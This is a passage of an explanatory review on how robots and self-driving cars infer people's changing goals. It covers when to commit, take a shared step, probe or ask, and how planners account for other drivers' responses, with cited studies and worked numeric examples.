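*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) speeds up a similar method enough to use it in a room with several people. The robot estimates β and the goal together, then simulates 8,192 possible futures at once on a graphics chip. It can make about 125 predictions a second for one person. With five people and 21 possible goals, it made 11 predictions a second while driving among the people at an average of 0.7 metres per second.

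In the trials, widening the predictions also made the robot too cautious when several people were in the room, because their predicted positions covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues fixed this by adding an assumption to the model that people who are standing still won't suddenly move fast. There were also near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour.

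When someone leaves a goal, this robot resets its belief about where they will go next. That suits people who finish one errand before starting another, as the participants did. It helps less when someone changes their mind halfway across the room, because the published belief update has no term for switching goals.

Sometimes a robot needs to recheck a single conclusion rather than its whole model. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, a person and a robot arm join wire connectors. If the person's hand seems to be reaching for the arm, the robot infers that they want to guide it by hand and moves toward their wrist. As it approaches, it keeps checking whether the hand is heading for one of the parts instead. If it estimates the probability of this at above 80% for more than a second, it stops approaching and returns to its own work. It lets the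 person take control only after it detects a push.

Two of the false alarms in this study had different causes. In one, the person's hand passed the arm on its way to a part, and the robot misread their intention. In the other, the person reached for the arm because they thought a joint had failed, then changed their mind and pulled back when they saw that it hadn't. The robot withdrew in both cases and didn't need to distinguish between them.

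Ten people tried the system with and without this check. They rated how well it understood when they wanted to guide it at 4.7 out of 5 with the check and 3.7 without. They also used less energy on average with the check, although that varied a lot from trial to trial.

### Recognising mistakes

Withdrawing works when the robot can safely do nothing, but a robot has to identify a person's mistake to help them recover from it.

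In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams Through Theory of Mind* (Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, 2011), a robot responds to a teammate's unexpected action by simulating several models of what they might be thinking and picking the most likely explanation. The teammate may know or believe something different from the robot, or may have the same information but have chosen another reasonable course of action. The models draw on research into human memory and perception. A related system, described by Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues in *ACT-R/E*, predicts, for example, that a person may forget something or be unable to see what the robot sees.

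In an experiment, people found robots that did this more natural and more intelligent than robots that stayed silent or only pointed out the discrepancy. The ratings measure people's impressions, so a robot could presumably earn the same ratings with a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model of people's mistakes matches human judgment. The model distinguishes three kinds of mistakes. A person can carry out an action wrongly, for example by dropping a block in the wrong place. They can plan badly because they look only a few steps ahead. They can also briefly confuse their goal with a similar one, as when someone trying to spell "pear" stacks the letters "paer".

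The model represents someone who plans a few steps, acts on that plan and then plans again. This person sometimes swaps the goal for a similar one by mistake, or takes a random action instead of the intended one. The observer infers the goal by inverse planning, allowing for these mistakes.

In one experiment, an agent in a maze wanted one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. On one path, it used its key on the first of two doors to a red gem without collecting the other keys, so it could no longer reach that gem. Viewers still realised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. A standard noisy-rational model instead came to favour a yellow gem as the goal, because that was now the only one the agent could reach. If a person got stuck in this way, a robot using the standard model would help them get the wrong gem.

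In another experiment, the agent spelled one of five listed words with blocks. When it stacked "paer", viewers guessed "pear", while the standard model rated "reap" more likely because it takes fewer moves from there. Overall, the full model matched people well, with correlations of 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for the words. It did slightly worse than simpler models on paths where the only mistakes were in carrying out actions.

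Viewers could often infer the goal without being able to explain the mistake. When asked afterwards, they noticed a mistake in 81% of the maze cases and 70% of the word cases that contained one, but they correctly identified wrongly executed actions only 20% of the time. A robot might likewise be right about the goal and wrong about the error, which becomes a problem if it tries to correct the person.

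The model allows for a temporary lapse but not a real change of mind. It also chooses a person's goal from a fixed list, so it can't handle someone who wants a gem that isn't in the maze.

### Goals that aren't on the list

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the confidence idea to what a person wants the robot itself to do. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and someone pushes the arm down because they want the cup closer to the table. If the robot has no way to represent height above the table, it may read the push as a wish about something else, such as the angle of the cup. The method estimates β along with the person's wishes. If none of the wishes it considers explains the push well, the estimate of β is low and the robot learns little from that push.

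Twelve people tried this. When they corrected something the robot couldn't represent, it learned fewer unintended lessons than a robot with a fixed β and ended up closer to the behaviour they wanted. The two robots did about equally well when people corrected something they could represent.

A robot's low confidence doesn't prove that the person's goal is missing from its list. In one study, researchers asked people to show a robot arm how to keep a cup near the table, and most lowered it gradually. The mathematically best path goes straight down to the table and stays there, so the robot rated these sensible demonstrations as poor even when the right goal was on its list. Its confidence was low after one demonstration, but a set of twelve led it to the right goal.

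Bobu and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a bad model of how people pursue goals. The problem can also come from the robot's sensors. According to *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (2026), software that estimates a person's body position from images still doesn't separate uncertainty from noisy observations from uncertainty due to the model's own limits.

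The opposite error worries Bobu and colleagues more. A person may want something that isn't on the list, but a listed goal may fit their actions so closely that the mismatch looks like slight noise. This is what happens with the woman walking to the chemist beyond the library. The more behaviour a model can fit, the more often this will happen. Allowing for goal switches makes this worse, because the robot can then explain almost any behaviour as a series of changes of mind. Bobu and colleagues left the case of people who change their minds to later work.

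The robot could also come up with new guesses about the person's goal as it watches. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models how people do this, using a game in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell any English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, 145 to 807 words are possible.

Their model proposes words that would complete what the agent has built so far, then drops those that the agent's actions make unreasonable. If the agent puts I on top of NK, "pink" is a natural guess. If it then puts T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling "pink" would need P next and probably wouldn't cover it. Looking only at which words complete the letters would miss this, since INK still matches most of "pink".

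In an experiment with 100 people, the model's guesses overlapped more with theirs than the guesses of two other models did. One of those models only completed the letters, and the other considered every possible word from the start. The best version of the model, which tracked two guesses at a time, scored 0.35 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, compared with 0.31 for considering every word. Two groups of people scored 0.44 against each other, so the model missed some of what people do. It was about as accurate as considering every word, but used far less computation.

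The model is useful for robots because the designer doesn't have to list the goals one by one. But it still needs a source of proposed goals, and here it uses English word frequencies. A kitchen robot would need to know which ingredients and steps tend to go together, and it would still miss a dish unlike any it had learned about. The model also assumes that the agent is spelling one word throughout.

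### One action with three explanations

The moment when the cook put yogurt in the glass is a good test of these methods. In the trial by Ghose and colleagues, she had switched to a parfait, but a robot that has seen only the berries, the running blender and the yogurt can't be sure of that.

| Why she put the yogurt in the glass | What she will probably do next | How the robot could help |
|---|---|---|
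| She meant to put it in the blender | Tip it into the blender and add the berries | Leave the blender on |
| She has switched to a parfait | Add oatmeal and berries to the glass | Fetch the oatmeal |
| She is making a layered drink that isn't on the robot's list | Blend the berries alone and pour them over the yogurt | Leave the yogurt where it is |

At this point the answer depends mostly on the robot's prior assumptions. Suppose one action in ten is a mistake, and one mistake in ten puts an ingredient in the wrong container. Then a slip like this one happens once in 100 actions. Suppose also that she switches once in 29 steps, that one switch in five is to a parfait, and that one in three people who switch to a parfait starts with the yogurt. That combination happens about once in 435 steps, so a slip is more than four times as likely. If she instead makes a mistake only once in 100 actions,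 the switch is more than twice as likely as the slip. To include the layered drink, the robot would need an estimate of how often people want things its designer never thought of, and it's hard to see where that estimate would come from.

Ghose and colleagues' method infers a parfait in all three cases. If she then blends the berries, no recipe fits everything she has done. The robot can explain most of her actions by ignoring the yogurt in the glass, so it goes back to inferring a smoothie. That is right if she put the yogurt there by mistake, but if she is making the layered drink, the robot may pour her yogurt into the blender.

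The model by Alanqary and colleagues can treat the yogurt as a slip and still infer that she wants a smoothie. If she then adds oatmeal, it can switch to the parfait, but only by inferring that she wanted one all along and turned on the blender by mistake. The robot would then give the right help based on a wrong account of what happened. The simulations of Hiatt and colleagues could also include the possibility that she has information the robot lacks, but the robot would still need a model in which someone might want the layered drink.

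A robot that uses the method of Fisac and colleagues and assumes the person's goal is fixed would lose confidence in all three cases, because neither a smoothie nor a parfait explains both the blender and the glass. That doubt is reasonable, and a quadcopter can act on it by keeping its distance, but a kitchen robot can't help someone cook that way. If the designer also lets the goal change, a switch to parfait would explain both actions, and the robot would become confident again even if she is making the layered drink.

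The robot could come up with the layered drink only by using the approach of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and only if it had learned that people pour blended fruit over yogurt.

Her next action will narrow the possibilities but may leave more than one. If she adds oatmeal to the glass, she is probably making a parfait. If she puts the berries in the blender, a parfait becomes unlikely, but she may still have slipped or be making the layered drink. Those two differ only in what she does with the yogurt. Until she touches the yogurt again, the robot should leave the glass alone, but it can safely move the berries closer to her, since she needs them in every case.

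## Acting before the goal is certain

Moving the berries closer to the cook is one of four ways to respond to an uncertain goal.

- Commit to the likeliest goal. The robot decides that she wants a smoothie and pours milk into the blender.
- Take a shared step, meaning one that helps with several of the goals she might have, such as fetching the berries.
- Probe, which means acting mainly to see how she reacts. The robot reaches for the blender and watches whether she stops it.
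- Ask her.

One action can serve two of these purposes. For example, the robot built by Ghose and colleagues takes shared steps partly to get the cook to reveal their goal. A pure probe, by contrast, is an action the robot would have no reason to take if it already knew the goal.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose the cook wants either a smoothie or a parfait. The robot earns 10 points for helping with the right one, loses 5 for helping with the wrong one, and earns 6 for doing a step that both recipes share. It loses 1 point for interrupting her to ask which she wants. We assume that she answers correctly and that the robot then earns 10, so asking is worth 9.

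If the robot gives the smoothie a probability of 0.6, committing to it earns an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points, less than the shared step. At 0.9, committing earns 8.5, more than the shared step. The two options earn the same at a probability of about 0.73. Committing earns more than asking only when the probability is above 0.93.

Suppose that probing also reduces the robot's reward by 1 and that her reaction points to the right recipe nine times in ten. At a belief of 0.6, the robot should follow whatever her reaction suggests, which earns 8.5 − 1 = 7.5 on average. At 0.9, a reaction that points to the parfait returns the robot to even odds, so it should then take the shared step. Probing at this belief earns 8.1 on average, slightly less than committing immediately.

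Now suppose there is a 25% chance that she will change to the other recipe after the robot has helped but before she uses the help. A robot that is 90% sure she wants a smoothie now should expect her to want one later with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The value of committing falls to 5.5. Asking loses even more value, falling to 5.25, because her honest answer will be out of date a quarter of the time. The berries are still worth 6 because they go into both recipes.

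| Response | Belief 0.6 | Belief 0.9 | Belief 0.6, may switch | Belief 0.9, may switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 4 | 8.5 | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| Shared step | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Probe | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Ask | 9 | 9 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

Being able to undo an action is also more valuable when the person might switch goals. If the robot can take back its help, so that a wrong guess loses 1 point instead of 5, it saves 4 points each time it is wrong. At a belief of 0.9, that saves 0.4 points on average if she can't switch and 1.2 if she might. So a robot that expects changes of mind should be more willing to set out an empty blender than to fill it. It should also wait to ask its question until just before a step it can't undo, so that she has less time to change her mind after answering.

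Asking is the best choice in the first two columns only because the penalty for interrupting is small and the answer is reliable. If the penalty were 4 points, the robot should probe at a belief of 0.6 and commit at 0.9. The values in the table also account for only one decision, which undervalues the shared step, because the robot can still commit or ask afterwards with more evidence.

### Committing to the likeliest goal

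A robot can more safely act on a guess about a person's goal if it keeps reconsidering that guess. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* with an online game in which a person and a simulated robot shared five or six tasks scattered around a screen. Either of them could do some tasks alone, while others needed both at the same spot. When the person clicked on a task, their avatar moved toward it along a curved path.

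The predictive robot used inverse planning to guess which task the person's avatar was heading for. It then assumed that they would both complete the remaining tasks in the fastest order, and planned its own route to match. If the avatar's next movements suggested a different task, the robot made a new plan. Liu and colleagues compared it with a reactive robot, which replanned only when the person reached a task, and a fixed robot, which kept its original plan unless that became impossible.

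The analysis covered 196 people, who each played 45 rounds, 15 with each of three robots (fixed, reactive and predictive). The predictive robot was wrong about the person's goal 27% of the time. Teams still finished each round 0.47 seconds faster with it than with the reactive robot, and 0.52 seconds faster with the reactive robot than with the fixed one. For half the participants, the predictive robot was given the chosen task at once instead of inferring it, and this version saved 0.69 seconds per round over the reactive robot.

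People rated the robot that had to infer their goals 0.91 points higher than the reactive one on a seven-point scale covering qualities such as trust and fluency. Their preference for predictive robots grew as they played.

A wrong guess in this game led to little more than a short trip in the wrong direction. If we lower the penalty for wrong help in the cooking example from 5 points to 0, committing at a belief of 0.6 becomes as good as the shared step. Participants couldn't redirect their avatar once it started moving, so the study shows that a robot can keep up with a series of goals, but not that it can detect when someone abandons one.

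A robot can also act before it is certain of the goal and let the person stop it. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) gave customers in a simulated restaurant a button to signal to a robot waiter only that something had gone wrong. A language model then inferred what the mistake might be and replanned. The robot delivered the right items in 21 of 38 trials without the button (55%) and 43 of 50 with it (86%).

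The button probably accounts for about half of that improvement. Only eight of the 43 successes came after someone pressed it, and without those eight, the success rate would have been 70%. Different customers took part in the two conditions, which may explain some of the rest. Average anxiety about the robot's behaviour was 3.1 out of 5 without the button and 2.2 with it. Terashima and colleagues suggest that simply having a way to correct the robot reassured people, although seeing it make fewer mistakes may also have helped. Some customers, especially children, didn't press the button even when the robot failed.

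In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, the robot starts to help when its belief in one goal passes 0.8. Its motion then makes up only a tenth of the combined command, so the person can always overrule it. The robot also caps its belief at 0.95 to avoid overconfidence. Twelve people used it for tabletop tasks, and eleven preferred it to the alternatives. Participants took about as long as they did without help, but spent less of that time steering. One of the alternatives took over the whole task once it had settled on a goal, and users complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

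### Helping with several goals at once

Many systems give no help until they can predict a single goal with confidence. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) calls this predict-then-act and argues that it often withholds help when help would be most useful.

In one feeding study, people used a joystick to position a robot's fork above one of three bites of food. Whichever bite they wanted, they first had to turn the fork to point downward, which was slow because the joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. A predict-then-act system didn't help with this step because it couldn't yet predict which bite the person wanted. It took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help, and its confidence was too low 69% of the time.

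The best plan would take into account everything the robot might learn later, but working that out is too slow for a robot that has to respond to a joystick. Hindsight optimization simplifies the problem by assuming that the robot will learn the goal immediately after its next action. Javdani and colleagues write the rule in terms of costs, but in terms of rewards it is:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(s,a)$$

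Here *b(g)* is the robot's belief in goal *g*. *Q* is the total reward the robot can expect if *g* is the goal and the robot takes action *a* now and acts perfectly afterward. The robot averages this reward over all the goals, weighted by *b(g)*, and takes the action with the highest average. Turning the fork downward scores well because it brings every bite closer to being eaten. As one goal becomes likelier, the robot's help gradually shifts toward it. The system can update its help 50 times a second.

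Under this simplification, the robot never probes or asks. It is programmed to assume that the goal will soon become known whatever it does, so it places no value on gathering information now. Javdani and colleagues think this suits shared control, where the joystick constantly supplies new evidence. To gather information on purpose, the robot would have to move the fork to wherever the person's commands for different bites would differ most. The researchers also cite earlier work suggesting that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

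The analysis covered 22 people. With hindsight optimization, people got the bite they wanted more often and sooner than with the predict-then-act system or no help. Participants also ranked hindsight optimization above the predict-then-act system, although they felt less in control. The robot was faster still when it chose the bite and did everything itself, but one person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

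In an easier task, ten people with experience in robotics picked up objects with the same two kinds of help. They were quicker and used the joystick less with hindsight optimization. Most still leaned toward the predict-then-act system, though the difference was not statistically significant. One participant disliked feeling that the robot "has a mind of its own".

The robot can also run out of steps that serve every possible goal. When its hand is directly between two objects, moving toward one means moving away from the other. The feeding robot had a different problem. When its camera misjudged where a bite was, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it.

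*Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to a robot with its own task. A person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot stamped them, and the robot tried to avoid whichever box the person was about to use. It only needed to head for a box the person probably didn't want, so it could act without knowing which one they would choose.

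Twenty-eight people tried the hindsight optimization robot, a predict-then-act robot, and one that stamped the boxes in a fixed order. Hands came within 8 centimetres of each other 0.44% of the time with the predict-then-act robot and never with the hindsight robot. People waited 0.46 seconds for the hindsight robot and 1.62 for the fixed-order one. But the hindsight robot took 64.6 seconds to finish stamping, compared with 56.7 for the predict-then-act robot and 46.4 for the fixed-order one.

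People gave lower ratings after a near-collision, but otherwise the type of robot made no difference to their ratings. The study also can't show how much of the benefit came from considering several goals, because the predict-then-act robot chose a box once it was 50% confident and then stopped watching the person, while the hindsight robot watched throughout. A robot that committed to one goal but kept checking, as in the game by Liu and colleagues, might have avoided people's hands just as well.

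### Acting to find out

A driver who wants to change lanes may edge toward the next lane to see whether the car there will make room. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) gave a self-driving car a way to plan such moves. The method was designed to estimate whether another driver was attentive or distracted, a lasting condition rather than a goal, but the same calculation could apply to goals.

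The car's reward has two parts:

$$r = \bigl[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\bigr] + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}, \qquad H(b) = -\sum_{\varphi} b(\varphi)\log b(\varphi)$$

*H*, the entropy, measures how uncertain the belief is, and φ (phi) stands for the driver's possible states. With a base-2 logarithm, even odds between two states have an entropy of 1, and odds of nine to one have an entropy of 0.47. A probe that moves the belief from even odds to nine to one therefore scores 0.53. The term *r*<sub>goal</sub> covers the car's ordinary aims, such as avoiding a collision, and λ (lambda) sets their weight.

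Before it moves, the car predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would each respond to a manoeuvre. It favours manoeuvres that would make the two drivers behave very differently. It nudged into a neighbouring lane, braked in front of the car behind, and inched into an intersection, all without hand-written rules for these actions.

Eight people faced these manoeuvres in a driving simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. In both cases, the probing car assigned a higher probability to the driver's true state than a car that only watched. When distraction seemed likely, the probing car also drove more carefully by moving back into its own lane, braking less sharply, or backing out of the intersection.

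The study didn't test whether drivers would accept being treated this way. A car that noses into a lane appears to be merging, so the other driver may brake for a merge that isn't planned. When people are asked a question, they at least know they are being asked something.

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) limits the risk of its probes, which helps with safety but doesn't answer that objection. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of earlier work, reports that probing also made driving more efficient, and adds plans meant to change what the other driver does.

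Sadigh and colleagues also assume that the driver's state stays fixed, and they point out that a probe might change it, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive. A probe could change a person's goal in the same way. They suggest that an assistive robot could commit to one goal to see whether the person objects. But a cook who sees the robot filling the blender may decide that a smoothie will do. The robot would then have influenced her goal, and it would treat her lack of objection as confirmation of its guess.

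### Asking

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a robot that asks questions only when it has a reason to. The robot generates several possible next actions and uses a model that handles images and text to select those that fit the instruction. Such models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers use a technique called conformal prediction. They first test the model on examples with known answers, then use the results to set a cutoff so that the options the robot keeps include the right one in a chosen share of cases.

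If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks something like "left or right?" If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and show it what to do, which takes them much more effort than answering a question. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement over uncalibrated methods when instructions were ambiguous. But the method relies on one instruction for the whole task, so it doesn't cover someone who changes their mind later.

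The 1-point penalty in the cooking example is also hard to measure. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), a robot interrupted its human teammate to learn about their task. The interruptions made people only slightly worse at a second task, but people found the robot significantly less helpful. A designer who looked only at performance would set the penalty too low.

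Timing probably matters too. Terashima and colleagues describe an experiment in which computer users were slower and more anxious, and made more errors, when they were interrupted in the middle of a task instead of at a natural break. This makes it difficult for a robot to follow a changing goal, because people can switch goals between breaks.

People also differ in when they want to be asked questions. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people taught a household robot about their belongings while they tidied up. One participant enjoyed chatting while working and felt more interrupted by questions afterwards. Another preferred to answer later in a comfortable place. A third had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first. With a similar delay, a cook who had switched recipes might give an accurate answer about the recipe she had abandoned.

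Some participants wanted more control over the exchange. One asked for a way to pause the questions when busy. Another was unhappy that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had remembered, so the participant could not correct a misunderstanding.

Explaining a question more fully doesn't necessarily make it easier to answer. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot either described the part of a task it didn't understand or showed how it would move, and then asked for a demonstration. Participants' workload was low either way, and tended to be slightly lower when the robot showed its movement. They weren't under time pressure, so the result might differ in a busy kitchen.

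### Confirming without words

The robot arm in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* tracks people's intentions at three levels, based on what they do with their hands. At the task level, it estimates which part the person is reaching for. At the interaction level, it estimates whether they are working on their own or want to guide the arm. At the verification level, it checks the estimate that they want to guide it.

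The filter assumes a 99% chance that an intention will last from one thirtieth of a second to the next, or about a one in four chance that it will change within a second. To avoid reacting to brief changes in its estimate, the robot adds a part to its list of jobs only after its confidence has stayed above 80% for two seconds. It moves toward the person's wrist only after its confidence has stayed above 90% for half a second.

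That approach lets the person say yes by taking hold of the arm, which they would have to do anyway to guide it, or no by carrying on with their work. The movement also shows them the robot's guess about what they want, which a secret test of their reactions would not.

The ten participants used four versions of the robot. Ratings are out of 5, and energy is the physical work a person did to move the arm.

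| Version | Time per trial | Failed parts per trial | Energy used | Physical fatigue | Felt safety | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works by itself | 103 s | 1.84 | none | 1.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Person guides it throughout | 64 s | 0 | 31.8 J | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Switches modes, no check | 171 s | 0 | 13.4 J | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Switches modes, with check | 167 s | 0 | 8.9 J | 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

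People were most satisfied with the version that checked its guess, even though it took more than twice as long as guiding the arm throughout. The checking version spared them most of the physical work and still let them fix failed parts. They rated their mental fatigue at 2.2 with the check and 2.9 without it. A factory might choose the fastest version, and ten people are too few to show how others would weigh speed against effort.

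Participants rated both versions that switched modes as feeling less safe than the simpler robots, although the difference between the version with the check and the robot that worked by itself was not statistically significant. One participant said of the hand-guided arm, "I felt relatively safe because the robot wasn't moving on its own." Another felt unsafe with a robot that sometimes kept out of the way and sometimes came closer to help.

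## How one car's plan changes what another driver does

When a car starts to merge, the driver behind may brake to make room or speed up to close the gap. The driver may also start to do one and then switch to the other. To merge, a self-driving car has to predict this response, which depends partly on how the car itself merges.

Many planners forecast where other cars will go, then choose a path that avoids them, without considering how that path might change what the other drivers do. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes this as treating other road users like moving obstacles. The approach works on a quiet road. In dense traffic, the forecast never includes other cars slowing down to make room, so the planner finds no gap and keeps waiting. Engineers call this the frozen-robot problem.

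Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) point out in *INTERACT* that more accurate forecasts don't solve this problem. Even a perfect forecast of what a driver will do if nobody merges doesn't show what they will do if somebody does.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that accounts for how another driver will respond to the car's actions. In a lane change, a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, while a car that models their response merges ahead, predicting that they will brake.

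### Planning through the driver's reply

The method first needs a reward function for the driver, which Sadigh and colleagues define as a weighted sum of a few features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to other cars. They recorded a person driving in a simulator and chose the weights that made the recorded driving most probable, assuming noisy-rational choice. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. All the recordings came from one driver, and the automated cars around that driver followed fixed routes.

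The planner then solves one optimization inside another:

$$u_H^*(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\bigl(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the current position and speed of both cars. The robot car's plan, *u*<sub>R</sub>, is a short sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and *u*<sub>H</sub> is the same for the driver. *R*<sub>H</sub> is the driver's total reward over that period, and *R*<sub>R</sub> is the robot car's. The upper line finds the driver's best reply to a given plan. The lower line finds the best plan for the robot car given that reply. The car carries out the first step of that plan, measures *x* again and repeats the calculation.

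Trying every plan would take too long, so the car starts with one and improves it by small adjustments. For each adjustment, it needs to know how the reply would shift. When the driver's reply is the best one, a tiny change to it has no effect on their reward, so the slope of *R*<sub>H</sub> is zero. If the robot's plan changes slightly, the reply has to change by just enough to make the slope zero again:

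$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

A simple example uses one number for each car. Suppose the robot car has moved *r* metres into the driver's lane and the driver brakes at *b* metres per second squared. The driver loses *b*² points for the discomfort of braking and (*b* − 2*r*)² for braking too little or too much to leave a comfortable gap. The slope of their reward with respect to *b* is 4*r* − 4*b*, which is zero when *b* = *r*, so the driver brakes 1 metre per second squared harder for each extra metre the robot car moves in. The formula gives the same rate of 1, because its first bracket is −4 and its mixed term is 4.

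Suppose the robot car loses 2 points for each metre it moves into the other driver's lane and gains 3 for each unit the other driver brakes, because the braking gives it room. If the driver brakes one unit per metre, the robot car gains 3 − 2 = 1 point for each metre it moves in. A planner that ignores the driver's response counts only the loss of 2, so it keeps the car in its own lane.

This search method finds the best plan near the starting one. If it starts from a plan to merge behind, it may never reach a plan to merge ahead, even if that would be better.

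### Assuming that the driver can foresee the plan

In these equations, the driver chooses the best response to the robot car's whole plan, including moves it hasn't made yet. A real driver sees only what the car has done so far. Sadigh and colleagues' general model accounts for this by having the driver guess the rest of the plan from the car's earlier movements. They then simplify the model by assuming that the guess is correct, arguing that the planning period is short enough for a person to extrapolate the car's course.

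The simplification also avoids a much harder calculation. If both sides tried to anticipate each other, the planner would have to solve a game by finding a pair of plans that are each the best reply to the other. That is too slow for a moving car, and a game can have several such pairs with no obvious way to choose between them. Sadigh and colleagues also doubt that people drive this way, because people don't solve games in everyday life, except when playing ones like chess. In their version, the car leads and the driver follows, taking the car's plan as given.

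So the model leaves out drivers who try to change the car's plan, such as someone who speeds up to show that they won't let it in. Sadigh and colleagues accept that their model would fail with an adversary, but they expect it to be good enough for ordinary driving.

The assumption could also make the car predict the other driver's reaction too early. When the car starts drifting toward the next lane, the other driver may briefly be unsure whether it is merging or just steering imprecisely. The model predicts that they will brake for the merge as soon as the drift begins. If they brake half a second later, the gap will be smaller than the car planned for.

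A planner that assumes the driver already knows its plan will not favor movements that make the plan clear unless its designer adds that preference. Some movements are clear anyway. Crosato and colleagues describe research in which pedestrians felt comfortable and started crossing quickly when a car slowed early and braked lightly. Cars that crept toward pedestrians while yielding could be harder to understand.

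### What the cars did and how people replied

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. The comparison car had a reward for driving fast and avoiding collisions. The experimental car had the same reward plus extra points for affecting the driver in a particular way, and nobody programmed the manoeuvres by hand.

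| Effect the car was rewarded for | What the car did | What drivers did | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver slows down | Merged in front of them | Drove more slowly | F = 228.5, p < 0.0001 |
| The driver moves left or right | Blocked two lanes, leaving a third free | Moved further to the intended side | F = 55.6; p < 0.0001 for left, p < 0.001 for right |
| The driver crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | Crossed first more often | χ² = 106.4, p < 0.0001 |

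The F and χ² values compare the effect with the variation that chance would produce, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the car's behaviour made no difference. These effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. The tests don't measure how large the effects were, and people's driving didn't match the model's predictions exactly.

The car also merged ahead when its only extra goal was to reach its destination sooner. An ordinary driving goal can therefore produce the same behaviour as a goal of slowing other drivers down, which has no practical use in itself.

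The experiment shows that a car can plan to change what drivers do and succeed. It doesn't show that modelling the driver's response makes a car drive better, because the two cars had different rewards. Testing that would require comparing two cars with the same reward, one of which treats the driver as a moving obstacle. In their 2018 journal paper, Sadigh and colleagues report that the car that models the driver's response is more efficient in such a comparison.

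### What a late change of mind would cost

Suppose merging ahead earns the car 10 points if the driver yields and loses 100 if they don't. Merging behind earns 4 points whatever the driver does. If *p* is the probability that the driver yields, merging ahead earns 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average, or 110*p* − 100. This is more than the 4 points from merging behind only if *p* is above about 94.5%.

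If the other driver has a 97% chance of starting to yield, merging ahead is worth 6.7 points and is the better choice as long as drivers who start to yield never change their minds. If 3% of them do change their minds and speed up, the probability that the driver is still yielding when it matters falls to 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94.1%. Merging ahead is then worth only 3.5 points, so the car should merge behind. A reversal rate of just over 2.5% is enough to change the decision.

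If the merge requires two drivers to yield and they decide independently, each must be at least 97.2% likely to yield. Sadigh and colleagues modelled only one driver at a time and listed this as a limitation.

The car can reduce the risk by keeping the option to drop back. If it can do so safely in half the cases where the driver doesn't yield, losing 5 points instead of 100, the threshold falls from 94.5% to 90.4%. Replanning at every step helps, but only until the car has moved too far to drop back.

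The planner in the 2016 paper predicts the driver's single best reply and plans as though that reply were certain, without using a threshold. If the driver gains just 1 point more by yielding, the best reply is to yield, so the planner assigns merging ahead a value of 10. Under noisy-rational choice with β = 1, however, this driver yields only 73% of the time, and merging ahead is worth about −20. Sadigh and colleagues used noisy-rational choice to learn the driver's reward function but left the noise out when they planned. They describe probabilistic prediction as an important next step.

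A driver who stops yielding may have switched goals, or may just have noticed a lorry coming up behind that makes braking look dangerous. For planning the merge, the reason matters less than how often drivers stop yielding. That rate is hard to estimate from studies of driver decisions, which tend to record one decision per encounter.

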